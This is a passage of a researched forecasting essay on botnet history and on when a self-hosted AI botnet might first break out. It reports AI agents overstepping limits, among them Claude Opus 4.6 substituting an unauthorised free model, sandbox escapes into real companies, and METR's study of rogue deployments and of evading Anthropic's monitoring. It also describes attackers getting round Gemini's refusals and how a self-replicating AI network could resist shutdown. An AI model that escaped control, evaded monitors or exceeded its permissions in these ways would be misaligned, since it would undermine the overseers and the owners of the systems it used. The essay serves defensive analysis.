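Home routers had a similar effect, largely by accident. A router lets all the devices in a home share one Internet address. It usually drops traffic that no device requested, because it has no record of which device should receive it. Many early cable customers had plugged a single PC straight into the modem, where any worm could reach it. As households bought more computers and put routers in front of them, the spread of broadband added fewer exposed PCs. This may be one reason large worm outbreaks became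 rare after 2004 even though home broadband kept growing.

Internet providers could act on many homes at once. After the worms of 2003, many providers blocked the types of connection that Windows worms used, which protected even customers who knew nothing about firewalls. They could also disconnect infected customers or warn them, as the Comcast engineers recommended. But providers had to pay for the support calls that followed, while most of the damage from a bot fell on other networks.

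### Networks without a command server

Seizing a botnet's command server cuts the operator off from all the machines at once, but leaves them infected. After the Emotet takedown in January 2021, German police used the seized servers to send the infected computers an update that deleted the malware that April.

Storm, a botnet that appeared in 2007, had no central server that defenders could seize, because its machines relayed instructions to one another in a peer-to-peer network. Microsoft added Storm to the removal tool it distributed with Windows updates, and the tool cleaned more than a quarter of a million computers. Researchers also joined the network by posing as infected machines, which let them map it and interfere with its messages. Storm had largely disappeared by the end of 2008.

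Machines infected with Conficker, which appeared that November, instead calculated a new list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. The operators needed to control only one address on the list. Researchers worked out the lists in advance, and a coalition of companies and Internet bodies registered the addresses first. The operators then raised the number to 50,000 a day and let the machines communicate directly with each other. The coalition got the organisations that manage domain names in more than 100 countries to help block the new addresses.

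The coalition largely kept Conficker's operators from using the infected machines, but it could not clean them. Nearly a million were still infected six years later. If the peak was about 10 million, the number of infected machines halved only about every 22 months, even though the operators had abandoned them.

The peer-to-peer botnet Sality lasted even longer. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, it had been infecting computers since 2003 and enabled cyberattacks and cryptocurrency theft. Investigators and the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it at the end of August 2026 by diverting the infected machines' peer-to-peer traffic, while police in four countries acted against domain names linked to it. Another peer-to-peer botnet, Mozi, became inactive in late 2023 after somebody activated a kill switch. Another group later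 reused Mozi's peer-to-peer code, according to TrendAI's *The Industrialization of Botnets*.

Decentralised control therefore made botnets much harder to stop, but defenders could still attack them. A peer-to-peer network has to accept messages from unknown machines, and defenders exploited this against Storm and Sality.

### Mirai, Aisuru and Kimwolf

Firewalls and automatic updates had made PCs harder to infect by 2016, but that year the Mirai botnet showed how many other home devices could be taken over. It infected routers, security cameras and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million Internet addresses for its connection attempts. Because home devices' Internet addresses keep changing, the team counted the devices that were searching for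 victims at the start of each hour.

Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. Its size stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Restarting a device removed the infection but not the weak password, so Mirai could infect it again. The September plateau roughly matches the growth model's prediction for such a network, with new infections replacing losses.

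The same data show that extrapolating from an early doubling time can greatly overestimate growth. Antonakakis and colleagues report that Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red and 9 for Blaster. Mirai had 11,000 devices after ten minutes, and if it had kept doubling every 75 minutes, it would have passed 600 million within the first day. It doubled only two or three more times in that time. An AI network's growth could also slow quickly once it had taken over the easiest targets, so the 70 days in the example are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

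Three Internet providers accounted for about 30 percent of Mirai's decline. The number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent at a Colombian provider, 90 percent at a Vietnamese one and 80 percent at another in Latin America. Antonakakis and colleagues think the providers may have taken action but did not confirm this. Mirai peaked in November after a new version attacked certain home routers, and it shrank after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Ten networks held 44 percent of Mirai's devices in September, so a few providers could have removed nearly half of them.

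The botnets of 2025 were larger. According to the journalist Brian Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2025), researchers first identified Aisuru in August 2024, and by October 2025 it had spread to at least 700,000 routers, cameras and similar devices. That month, Aisuru's network helped start another botnet, Kimwolf, which mainly infected Android TV boxes. The Chinese security firm XLab took over one of Kimwolf's command addresses, and on 4 December 2025 devices contacted it from 1.83 million Internet addresses (*Kimwolf Exposed*).

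Some of those addresses may have belonged to the same device. But XLab could see only some of the command addresses, and many devices were off at any given time, so it still estimates that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices. Its daily count later fell to about 200,000, but the operators had moved their devices to new servers that XLab couldn't observe, so the drop isn't evidence that devices were cleaned.

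Kimwolf got past home routers to these TV boxes through residential proxy services, which sell customers the use of other people's home connections. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security firm Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that after one takedown effort the botnet grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. The epidemic model describes this growth poorly because Kimwolf's operators could reach a huge number of vulnerable homes through one company's service and did not have to wait for each infected device to find the next.

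Defenders repeatedly tried to cut the operators off. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* reports that the network company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of the two botnets' command servers in four months. In January 2026 Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf had been using. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported, but other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. On 19 March authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

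Even that did not end Kimwolf. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version that has been active since February and whose command system the authorities can't disable by seizing domain names. Researchers don't know whether the original operators made it. Police arrested a Canadian man in May on suspicion of running the botnet.

Kimwolf shows that criminals can control around two million home devices for months while security companies and governments try to stop them. It doesn't show how long they keep any particular device, which the growth model needs, because a botnet can stay the same size while its members change constantly, especially if the owners never fix the weakness. Rival criminals also remove machines from a botnet. According to TrendAI, botnets routinely delete their competitors from a device to avoid sharing its processor.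 A language model needs nearly all of a TV box's memory, so it would have to keep such rivals off its devices.

An existing botnet could also give an AI network a head start. Someone who already controlled two million TV boxes could install a model on them without waiting for copies to spread, so the network's initial size would depend on the size of the botnet rather than on a doubling time. The network would not be an AI replicator until the copies began adding machines without help.

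### Whether anyone could switch it off

A common worry about self-hosted AI networks is that nobody could shut one down, because each copy has its own model and can decide for itself what to do. WannaCry is a precedent for this. Hutchins's kill switch stopped it from encrypting files in 2017, but the worm is still spreading. He notes in the MalwareTech essay that anyone who puts an empty server online and records the attacks on it will still see WannaCry among them. Nobody commands the worm, so police have no operator to arrest and no server through which to delete it, which is how they deleted Emotet.

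An AI network might still depend on services that others could withdraw. If a public site stopped offering the weights, existing copies would keep running and could send the weights to new machines themselves. But if the copies used a hosted model and its provider refused their requests, the whole network would stop working, including machines nobody had found.

Splitting a model across several home devices creates another weakness. Each group must replace any device that drops out, so it has to let unfamiliar machines join. Defenders could add their own machines, as they did against Storm, and then record the other machines' addresses or return false results. Nobody has tried this against an AI network. A copy that ran on a single computer and contacted no others would avoid the problem, but its operator couldn't give it orders.

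Owners could also notice the electricity a model uses. A gaming PC that ran one continuously might draw around 300 watts, or about 7 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a quarter of what an average American home uses. That would raise the household's bill and warm the room. A TV box uses only a few watts, so its owner would be more likely to notice films stuttering. Many people would respond by restarting the box. If that removed the infection, as it did with Mirai, the restart would count towards the removal rate even though the owner never knew about the network.

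Internet providers have better information than owners but may have less reason to act against an AI network than they had against Aisuru. Some of Aisuru's floods sent more than 1.5 terabits per second out of customers' homes, enough to disrupt the providers' own service, and large providers began sharing lists of its command servers. An AI network that used its machines to compute and send copies of itself would not disrupt their service in this way.

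Defenders can also use AI, for example to sort security alerts, but Hutchins doubts that this will help companies much. He cites CrowdStrike figures showing that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine or gain higher privileges, whereas many companies take days to act on an alert. Sorting alerts faster doesn't shorten the rest of that delay. He would prefer companies to let their existing security software isolate suspicious machines automatically, which requires no AI. His objection applies less to a network that takes three days to double, because a company that responded within two days would still remove machines faster than the network could replace them.

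Ordinary security measures would also slow an AI network's growth, because failed attempts use up computing time. Hutchins cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network that had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, each allowed up to 100 million tokens. A group of 15 TV boxes would need years to process that many tokens. Newer models may need fewer, and most home devices are far easier to enter than a company's whole network. But if better security doubled the work needed for each new copy, b would fall to 0.116 a day, and machines would have to last 8.7 days instead of 4.3 for the network to survive.

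Few of these measures reach TV boxes, which usually have no security software and may never get an update from the manufacturer. Removal would depend mainly on Internet providers. To shrink a network that doubled every three days, providers would have to find infected homes and cut them off within about four days on average. An AI system could help identify suspicious uploads, but a provider would still have to be willing to disconnect a paying customer over a TV box that seemed to work.

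## Who runs such networks, and what has been found outside laboratories

The people who flooded websites with traffic in 2000 and 2001 mostly wanted amusement or revenge. From about 2003, criminals could make money from hijacked home computers, which gave them a reason to replace the machines they lost. An AI network would also need somebody with a reason to run it, but criminals already have cheaper ways to use both hijacked devices and AI. In the cases researchers have documented so far, attackers used models that someone else hosted.

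### From pranks to income

Spam was the first large source of income for botnet operators. Email providers kept lists of servers that spammers used and blocked mail from those servers. A hijacked home PC's address wasn't on these lists, and once a provider added it, the spammer could switch to another PC. Sobig sent its spam this way in 2003, and botnet operators began renting machines to spammers.

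Each spam email earned almost nothing. In 2008 researchers at the University of California infiltrated the Storm botnet and tracked a campaign for an online pharmacy. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases of about $100 each. The researchers had access to only a small part of the botnet and estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day. The campaign could make a profit because other people paid for the computers and connections.

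Extortion brought in more money per victim. Online bookmakers were good targets because they took so many bets around big sporting events. When the bookmaker Canbet refused to pay $10,000, a gang took its site offline during the Breeders' Cup horse races, costing it more than $200,000 a day. In 2006, a Russian court sentenced three members of the gang to eight years in prison.

Advertising companies also paid people for each computer on which they installed the companies' software. Jeanson Ancheta, a young Californian, admitted in 2006 to collecting about $107,000 by secretly installing such software on more than 400,000 hijacked computers. He earned about 27 cents per computer, so the business was profitable only because infecting each additional computer cost far less.

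A hijacked machine is worth its daily income multiplied by the number of days it stays in the network. A machine that earns one cent a day for 30 days is worth 30 cents, so the operator profits from adding machines as long as each costs less than that to add. Income supports the growth rate b by paying people to write new versions after patches and to look for new ways in. Code Red's author earned nothing from the worm and so had no financial reason to keep it going. An abandoned network usually shrinks, though infections can outlast their operator's interest, as Conficker's did.

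AI could make a botnet's survival less dependent on income. Much of that income pays for human work, which would be unnecessary if a model could repair and extend the network by itself. A prankster could then start a lasting network and abandon it. So far, models have kept a worm going without help only in a laboratory.

### What an AI network could earn

Most ways of making money from hijacked devices don't need an AI model. Operators of botnets like Kimwolf can rent out home internet connections to customers who want to look like ordinary visitors to websites. Others use the devices' processors to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Kaspersky describes a mining network that spread by itself between badly secured servers without any AI, using one program to spread and another to mine a currency called Dero.

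The computing power of home devices is worth little to someone who wants to run a model. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, 15 TV boxes would together generate about 34,000 tokens a day. If a hosting company charged 50 cents per million tokens for the same model, an attacker could buy that output for less than two cents. A botnet of two million boxes would produce about $2,200 worth of tokens a day, while renting out their connections for one cent each per day would bring in $20,000. Both prices are assumptions, but the tokens would have to be worth about nine times as much to match the rental income.

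An operator could in principle do both, since a rented connection uses little of a box's processor. Mining cryptocurrency competes with the model directly, especially on powerful machines. Some attackers have chosen mining even on systems built to provide AI. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that attackers had taken over AI gateways, which pass customers' requests to hosted models, and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

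The model's work could be worth far more than its tokens would cost. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a single criminal whose agents collected the login details. RatHat, a criminal system for controlling infected phones, uses Google's Gemini to pick out the victims most worth robbing. The security firm Cleafy has traced nearly 100 installations of it since April, according to The Hacker News' *RatHat Android Malware Console Uses Gemini to Identify Higher-Value Victims* (2026). Criminals clearly find AI useful, but RatHat's users can use Gemini without running a model on the phones they infect.

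Hosted models seem to be popular with other attackers too. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Cisco's security researchers collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers were using commercial tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. But the logs came from applications of this kind, so we can't tell from them how many other attackers run their own models.

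### Whether stolen computing is free

Sceptics of self-sustaining AI argue that an AI hosting itself would have to compete for hardware. The best open-weight models, such as China's Kimi K3, need expensive machines, and a large company can run them more cheaply because it spreads the cost over many customers. The AI would also have to earn money against competitors with better models. Someone with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could probably have become rich with it in 2011, but a business relying on it today would lose to rivals with newer models.

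Making models much cheaper to run doesn't answer the point about competition, because it helps the competitors as well. A small model might become able to run a fraud that only the best models can run today, but by then criminals with better models would be running it too, and victims might have better defences.

Attackers who hijack machines don't pay for the hardware. The laboratory worm that ran on captured GPUs gained computing power with each machine it took over, at no cost to an attacker. Spammers undercut honest advertisers in the same way, even though their equipment was worse and few people wanted their product. An AI network on hijacked machines could likewise keep running on earnings too small to pay for hosting.

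But attackers can steal access to hosted models too. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *LLMjacking evolved* that attackers were building hacking tools with stolen AI computing. *LLMjacking* means using somebody else's model without paying, through either a stolen account key or a model server that its owner left open to the Internet. In Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*, researchers set up such servers as bait. In March 2026, one visitor checked which models a server had and then connected a set of hacking tools to it, apparently as a test, since they named no target. Someone who can use a strong model this way has little reason to split a weak one across TV boxes.

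Free hardware also has an opportunity cost. A GPU server that runs an attacker's model can't mine cryptocurrency at full speed at the same time, and the attacker can't sell access to it without risking interference from the buyer. The network would also need builders willing to risk prison. An AI network could still appear, but it would have to be more attractive to attackers than other criminal uses of the same machines.

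The main advantage of self-hosting is that no provider can close the account. This advantage grows as providers get better at detecting criminals and as owners secure their model servers, and it matters more to people who aren't seeking profit. Russia gained no ransom income from NotPetya, and the attackers of 2000 spent months building networks for fun. The economic argument is therefore good evidence against a large criminal business built on self-hosted AI in the near future, but weak evidence against a single worm released by a government or a bored teenager.

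### AI systems acting on their own

An AI system might also spread without anyone telling it to. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, analysed this possibility in 2024 and called it *rogue replication*. It considered AI agents that escape human control, earn money, buy computing power and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It calculated, for example, that agents with 5 percent of the market for business email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The analysis was about future agents, and no model at the time could do all the steps.

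In May 2026, METR published the first results of a study with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to the podcast host Wiblin, the study concluded that models inside all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running on company machines without permission. One METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks at Anthropic working out how a hostile version of Claude might do this. He found that a model could obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run roughly one copy of a leading model.

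Keeping the copy running was much harder. Rein expected staff to catch a rogue model within days, or weeks at most, because any of the many things it would have to do could give it away. Rein also wrote descriptions of 16 good and 16 bad strategies for avoiding Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models were little better than chance at telling them apart. A rogue model would also have to pay for its own hosting. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of Internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs.

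This evidence predates the strongest models of late 2026, and it applies mainly to companies with staff who investigate odd activity. Nobody investigates odd activity on a TV box, so a model's poor judgement about hiding would matter less there. But a leading model can't run on TV boxes, and at Anthropic and OpenAI two people have to approve access to model weights. A model small enough for home devices would probably be worse at planning than the ones METR studied.

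Models may have a reason to take computing power even if spreading is not their goal, because companies train them to finish tasks and some tasks need more computing than the user has provided. Wiblin describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular paid account, found that the account had run out of credit, and searched the Internet for a free model to use instead. An agent that behaves like this could run extra copies of itself to finish a job, but it would have no obvious reason to keep them running afterwards.

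Models have also broken into real companies during security tests. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) traces Google's incidents to the same kind of faulty test environment that had caused trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one of Google's incidents, in May, Gemini stopped after recognising that it had entered a real system (The Hacker News, *Google Gemini Broke Into Real Company Systems After Security Test Domain Mix-Up*, 2026). Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* cites an account by the UK's AI Security Institute of agents that invented identities and tried to add malicious code to a public software project.

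These incidents are better evidence that models can attack systems than that they would do so on their own initiative, because the tests asked them to attack something. In Google's case, a mix-up over a web address led to the wrong target. The incidents show that models can get into real systems that nobody prepared for them, which the Palisade and Guan experiments could not show, though copying themselves onto those systems would have been a further step.

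### Botnets that use AI

Attackers outside laboratories have used the first two kinds of AI botnet, AI-written and provider-directed, but researchers have not confirmed a self-hosted one.

TuxBot v3 is a botnet that infects home devices and was written with the help of a language model. Researchers recovered its source code, and every file began with the model's safety disclaimer, which the developer evidently never noticed. According to *The Botnet That Shipped With Its Own AI Safety Warning Still Attached* (2026), its command server worked, but some of its exploits didn't. TuxBot is evidence that AI helps people write botnets and that it can leave them with code they don't understand.

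The best-documented provider-directed botnet had only eight machines, all in a dental clinic. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes it using 200 session logs from March and April 2026. A criminal controlled the machines by typing requests in ordinary Russian to Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers. The agent wrote the code, ran the server and fixed faults. The criminal wrote only 11 percent of the text in the logs.

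The six minutes in the title are the time the agent took to set up a new command server. The infected computers didn't all reconnect until two hours and 40 minutes after the first request, partly because the criminal had taken a break. Even so, defenders gain less by seizing a server when it can be rebuilt this easily. The instructions for rebuilding this one took up about 5 kilobytes, and anyone with a suitable agent could follow them.

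The criminal also asked for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. Gemini refused, although the criminal had got around its safety rules for other tasks. According to the logs, the criminal moved on to something else when they couldn't get around a refusal. The provider's rules therefore had some effect on an attacker with little skill. An open-weight model without those rules would have removed the obstacle, so attackers in this situation might find self-hosting attractive.

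Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* (August 2026) analyses a botnet of the same name, which is also provider-directed. The botnet's machines pass messages to one another without a central server, but only the controller uses AI. It sends information about the botnet to a hosted model, which suggests actions, and the operator has to approve the important ones. The ordinary bots spread the botnet using fixed code.

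ToxNetV2 uses GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that spread in Zhou and Freeman's trials. The botnet's operators could have run the model on their own hardware or on captured GPU servers, but they used Nvidia's hosting service. Nvidia can cut them off, so they seem to have valued convenience more than independence. This fits the economic argument well, though ToxNetV2 is only one botnet.

Carbonato comes closer to an AI replicator. The security company ThreatDown found the botnet through files its operators had left on an open server. It spreads on its own between servers whose owners left a management tool open to the Internet, and it installs an AI agent on each one, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026). The operators send the agent tasks through the messaging app Telegram, and a model hosted elsewhere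 generates the commands to carry them out.

Carbonato's harness copies itself from machine to machine, which would meet a loose definition of an AI replicator. But an ordinary script does the copying, so the botnet would keep spreading if its operators lost access to the model. They would lose only the ability to give orders in plain language. The agent's instructions list keys for AI services among the first things to steal, so the operators may be using the network to get more access to hosted models.

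A malicious agent that the security company Symantec caught in the summer of 2026 relied even more on other people's models. In *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, Poireault (2026) reports that the agent searched the Internet for exposed model servers and used them to plan attacks on other machines. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including breaking in, stealing passwords, installing mining software and reinfecting machines that owners had cleaned. The mining would bring in money, while the owners of the hijacked models would pay to run them.

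This agent falls between provider-directed and self-hosted. Some of the models it looks for run on their owners' machines, so the attacker would be using captured computing power, as a self-hosted network does. But the agent leaves the model where it found it, and the owner can cut off the attacker's access by closing the server. Symantec captured the instructions on a decoy server that didn't carry them out, so its record shows what somebody intended but not how many machines the agent took over.

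As of early December 2026, no self-hosted AI botnet has been publicly confirmed in the wild. According to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), Anthropic expected none to have appeared by October either, since it described AI worms as "months away".

Researchers would probably have found a large self-hosted network by now, because they monitor unused Internet addresses and run decoy servers. They found Kimwolf while it was still growing. A small network could more easily have escaped notice. Researchers learned about the dental clinic from an AI agent's session logs and about Carbonato from files left in the open, and a careful operator would leave neither. A self-hosted network also sends no requests to an AI company that could recognise them, so the people most likely to find one are the owners of the GPU servers it runs on.

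## Turning past delays into a forecast

A forecaster can estimate when a self-hosted AI botnet might appear by measuring how long earlier kinds of network took to go from a first demonstration to a large outbreak, then adding a similar delay to the date of the first AI demonstrations. Based on four earlier cases, this method gives a 50% chance of a large outbreak by about 2036. That date depends heavily on which cases are chosen, and the pace of AI progress is a good reason to expect an outbreak sooner.

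### What would count as an outbreak

The forecast needs an event that people could later agree had or hadn't happened. A suitable one is a security company, research group or government publicly confirming a network in the wild that has at least 1,000 hijacked machines, runs an AI model on them and uses the model to add more machines without a person's help.

Carbonato wouldn't count, however large it became, because its model runs elsewhere and an ordinary script does the copying. If Kimwolf's operators installed a model on their two million TV boxes, the network wouldn't count either until the copies started adding machines themselves. Machines that run part of a model count, so 67 groups of 15 TV boxes would be enough, but machines that only send queries to a captured GPU server don't. This makes the threshold hard to reach for a network like the one Guan and colleagues built, in which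 a few strong machines can serve many weak ones.

The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but a network of that size is unlikely to be somebody's test. Growing from one machine to 1,000 takes ten doublings. If machines stay in the network for ten days on average, the growth model from earlier gives a doubling time of 5.3 days, so this would take less than two months. The forecast therefore depends mainly on when somebody first releases an AI replicator that can survive outside a laboratory.

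### Four earlier delays

| Type of network | First demonstration | First famous outbreak | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network worms | Xerox worms, reported May 1980 | Morris worm, November 1988 | 8.5 years |
| Peer-to-peer botnets | Slapper, September 2002 | Storm, January 2007 | 4.3 years |
| Botnets of routers and other home devices | psyb0t, early 2009 | Mirai, August 2016 | 7.6 years |
| Phone worms | Cabir, June 2004 | None by December 2026 | 22.5 years so far |

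People usually date network worms from March 1982, when *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The delay should start about two years earlier, because *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) had already reported the work. Each worm ran on several idle computers at once. When one dropped out, the others found an idle replacement and restarted it with a copy of the worm.

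The Xerox computers accepted such requests by design, so the worms never had to break in. Even so, when Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight, they found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. The researchers had built in an emergency stop command, which ended the episode but left about 100 machines around the building out of operation. Later worms ran for weeks without trouble.

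Unlike the Xerox programs, the Morris worm broke into the machines it copied itself to. Spafford (1989), in *Crisis and aftermath*, dates its release to 2 November 1988 and notes that it affected only two families of computer, running versions of the same operating system. Programs could therefore copy themselves between machines set up to accept them more than eight years before anyone released one that spread on a large scale by breaking in. Zhou and Freeman's trial resembles the Xerox experiments in that no break-in was needed, since the emulated Android devices had no passwords. Guan's worm and the Palisade agents were closer to the Morris worm because they had to break in, although the researchers had made the targets easy.

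For peer-to-peer botnets, the delay depends heavily on what counts as large. *P2P worm targets Linux Apache Web servers* (Messmer, 2002) reported on 13 September 2002 that Slapper had started to spread, and that Symantec considered it the first worm to use peer-to-peer networking. Four days later, *Slapper worm slowly spreading* (Messmer, 2002) put the number of infected servers at 30,000 or more. If 1,000 machines count as large, the delay was a few days at most. The table's figure of 4.3 years is the time until Storm, which *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after* (Dark Reading, 2007) called the world's largest botnet.

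Historians of these botnets also disagree on the starting point. Wang, Sparks and Zou include Slapper among the early peer-to-peer botnets. *Peer-to-Peer Botnets*, by Grizzard, Sharma and colleagues, omits it and starts its timeline with a bot called Sinit in September 2003. Bitdefender dates the first experiments to 2004. The delay before Storm could therefore be from about three years to more than four.

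The figure for home devices has the same weakness as the one for peer-to-peer botnets. Mirai was the first device botnet most people heard about, because its floods of traffic took well-known websites offline, but it wasn't the first with thousands of machines. Psyb0t, which infected home routers, became public in early 2009, and estimates at the time ran as high as 100,000 infections. In 2012 an anonymous researcher took over about 420,000 badly secured devices to map the Internet.

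Cabir spread between phones over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Its creators sent it to antivirus companies as a demonstration, and copies later turned up in several countries. The phone's owner had to accept each copy, so Cabir was not strictly a worm. Later malicious programs infected many phones, usually because people were persuaded to install them, but no phone worm has spread by itself on a scale close to Mirai's.

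### From delays to a date

The wait for a phone worm outbreak is hard to include in an average because it hasn't ended. Leaving it out would make the average wait look too short, because only technologies that eventually produced an outbreak would be counted. Medical researchers face the same problem in survival studies. If they dropped every patient still alive at the end of a study, they would conclude that the disease killed people faster than it does. Instead, they count the time each surviving patient has lived so far and record that the patient has not died.

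The same method works here. The simplest version assumes that an outbreak is equally likely in every year of waiting. The four cases add up to 8.5 + 4.3 + 7.6 + 22.5 = 42.9 years of waiting, during which three outbreaks occurred. That is 3/42.9, or about 0.07 outbreaks per year. The chance of an outbreak within t years is then:

1 − e^(−0.07t)

The Palisade experiment appeared in May 2026 and the Guan worm in June, so the wait for an AI outbreak can be counted from the middle of that year. The formula gives a 10 percent chance of an outbreak by the end of 2027, 27 percent by the end of 2030 and 49 percent by the end of 2035. The chance reaches 50 percent after 0.693/0.07 = 9.9 years, in 2036.

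Without the phone worms, the rate would be 3/20.4, or about 0.15 a year, and the forecast would reach 50 percent in early 2031. Including that one unfinished case therefore moves the 50 percent date five years later. A forecaster can learn very little from the absence of an outbreak so far, because the formula gives only a 3 percent chance of one in the first five months.

Three outbreaks are too few to measure a rate well. Even if the four cases were a fair sample and the rate were constant, a standard 90 percent confidence interval for the even-odds date would run from 2030 to 2062.

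### Other choices of cases

The cases are not a fair sample, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. People remember outbreaks much better than demonstrations that no outbreak followed, so the list probably has too few unfinished cases. In 2016, for example, researchers showed that a worm could spread between smart light bulbs, and no outbreak has followed. The table shows how adding that case or making other plausible changes affects the forecast.

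| Cases used | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2030 | Even odds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cases above | 10% | 27% | 2036 |
| Without phone worms | 20% | 48% | 2031 |
| With smart light bulbs as a second unfinished case | 8% | 22% | 2038 |
| Outbreak means 1,000 machines in every case | 14% | 35% | 2033 |
| Only the Xerox worms and Cabir | 5% | 14% | 2048 |

The fourth row best matches the event being forecast because it applies the same 1,000-machine standard to past cases. Under that standard, Slapper and psyb0t have delays of almost zero, because attackers created both and the first known example of each was also the first outbreak. AI replicators started in laboratories, as the Xerox worms did, and Cabir also began as a demonstration. The last row uses only the Xerox worms and Cabir, so its estimate depends on a single outbreak in 31 years of waiting.

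Even the best-matched delays may not measure the right thing. The network that preceded the Internet had only a few hundred computers in 1981, so even a very good worm couldn't have infected 1,000 machines on it. Much of the 8.5-year delay before the Morris worm was due to this lack of targets. Millions of badly secured TV boxes are already available to an AI replicator, which mainly lacks a small model good enough to use them.

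Phones may be a poor match for a different reason. Their makers send out security updates and control which programs can run, while many TV boxes never get an update. A forecaster could plausibly argue that home devices therefore resemble Mirai's targets and that the phone case should be dropped. But the outside view is supposed to prevent this kind of special pleading. Anyone who drops phones because manufacturers protected them should be equally willing to drop network worms because their targets didn't exist yet. That would leave two cases, both botnets whose first examples were already attacks.

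The start date of the AI wait is also disputable. By early 2025, researchers had reported AI agents that made working copies of themselves without breaking into another computer. If that counts as the first demonstration, the wait began more than a year earlier. An earlier start would change a forecast made by adding an average delay to the start date. It barely affects a constant-rate forecast, which gives the same chance for next year however long the wait has already lasted.

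### How earlier predictions turned out

Some predictions about worms came true quickly. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), presented at a conference in August 2002, described worms that could spread around the world within 15 minutes. Five months later, Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine in about ten minutes. The researchers had expected faster worms to choose their targets more cleverly than Code Red did, but Slammer, like Code Red, searched for targets at random.

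Staniford and colleagues also warned about a slow worm that would be hard to detect and could take over more than 10 million computers. Conficker reached roughly that number from 2008, about six years after the warning, but it was highly visible.

In 2017 Derek Manky, a strategist at the security company Fortinet, predicted that botnets would give way to "hivenets" by the end of 2018, according to SC Media. These would be clusters of hijacked devices that learned by themselves and attacked without waiting for an operator's commands. Eight years after that deadline, human operators still direct the largest botnets.

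The sceptics SC Media interviewed made more accurate predictions. Javvad Malik of the security company AlienVault expected botnets to improve but not change completely. Ian Trump of Octopi Research Lab thought that criminals might well use AI, but that hijacked household devices had very little capacity to run it. Even one of Fortinet's engineers said it would be "some time" before attacks reached the level described. Trump's objection was decisive in 2018, when no model could plan a break-in, let alone do so while running on a few TV boxes, but it is much weaker now.

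Grizzard and colleagues made a third kind of mistake when they predicted, soon after Storm appeared, that peer-to-peer botnets might become more common than those with central servers because nobody could disable them by seizing one machine. They were right about that advantage, but Aisuru and Kimwolf still used command servers in 2025, because central control was easier for operators and they could usually replace a lost server. A self-hosted model is similarly harder for others to shut off than one running on somebody else's account or server, but attackers may be just as slow to want one while stolen accounts and exposed model servers remain easy to find.

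Staniford and colleagues predicted what attackers could do with the computers and worms of 2002, while Fortinet's prediction depended on software that nobody had. Current predictions about AI replicators fall between these two because researchers have demonstrated most of the parts, but no small model has yet combined them on real household devices.

### Forecasts based on current AI

Of the published forecasts, Zhou and Freeman's has the earliest date. It projects that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2, the large model that spread in the emulated-device trials, by the end of 2026, which is weeks away. Zhou and Freeman add that small self-hosted replicators "may be possible soon after".

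This forecast is for when a fairly narrow ability will appear, though its date is easy to misread as the date of an outbreak. Zhou and Freeman based the date on a general index of model performance, so a small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still fail to spread. They acknowledge this limitation. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who criticized their experiment, told people to stop confusing "speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities".

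Even if the projection is exactly right, several things must still happen before a network reaches 1,000 machines. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance of a suitable small model by the end of 2027, a 40 percent chance that somebody then builds and releases a working replicator by that date, and, if so, a 50 percent chance that it reaches 1,000 machines and researchers confirm it. The chance of all three would be 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18 percent. Raising the first number to 100 percent would add only two points. Most of the uncertainty is about what people will do with the model and how well it works on real networks.

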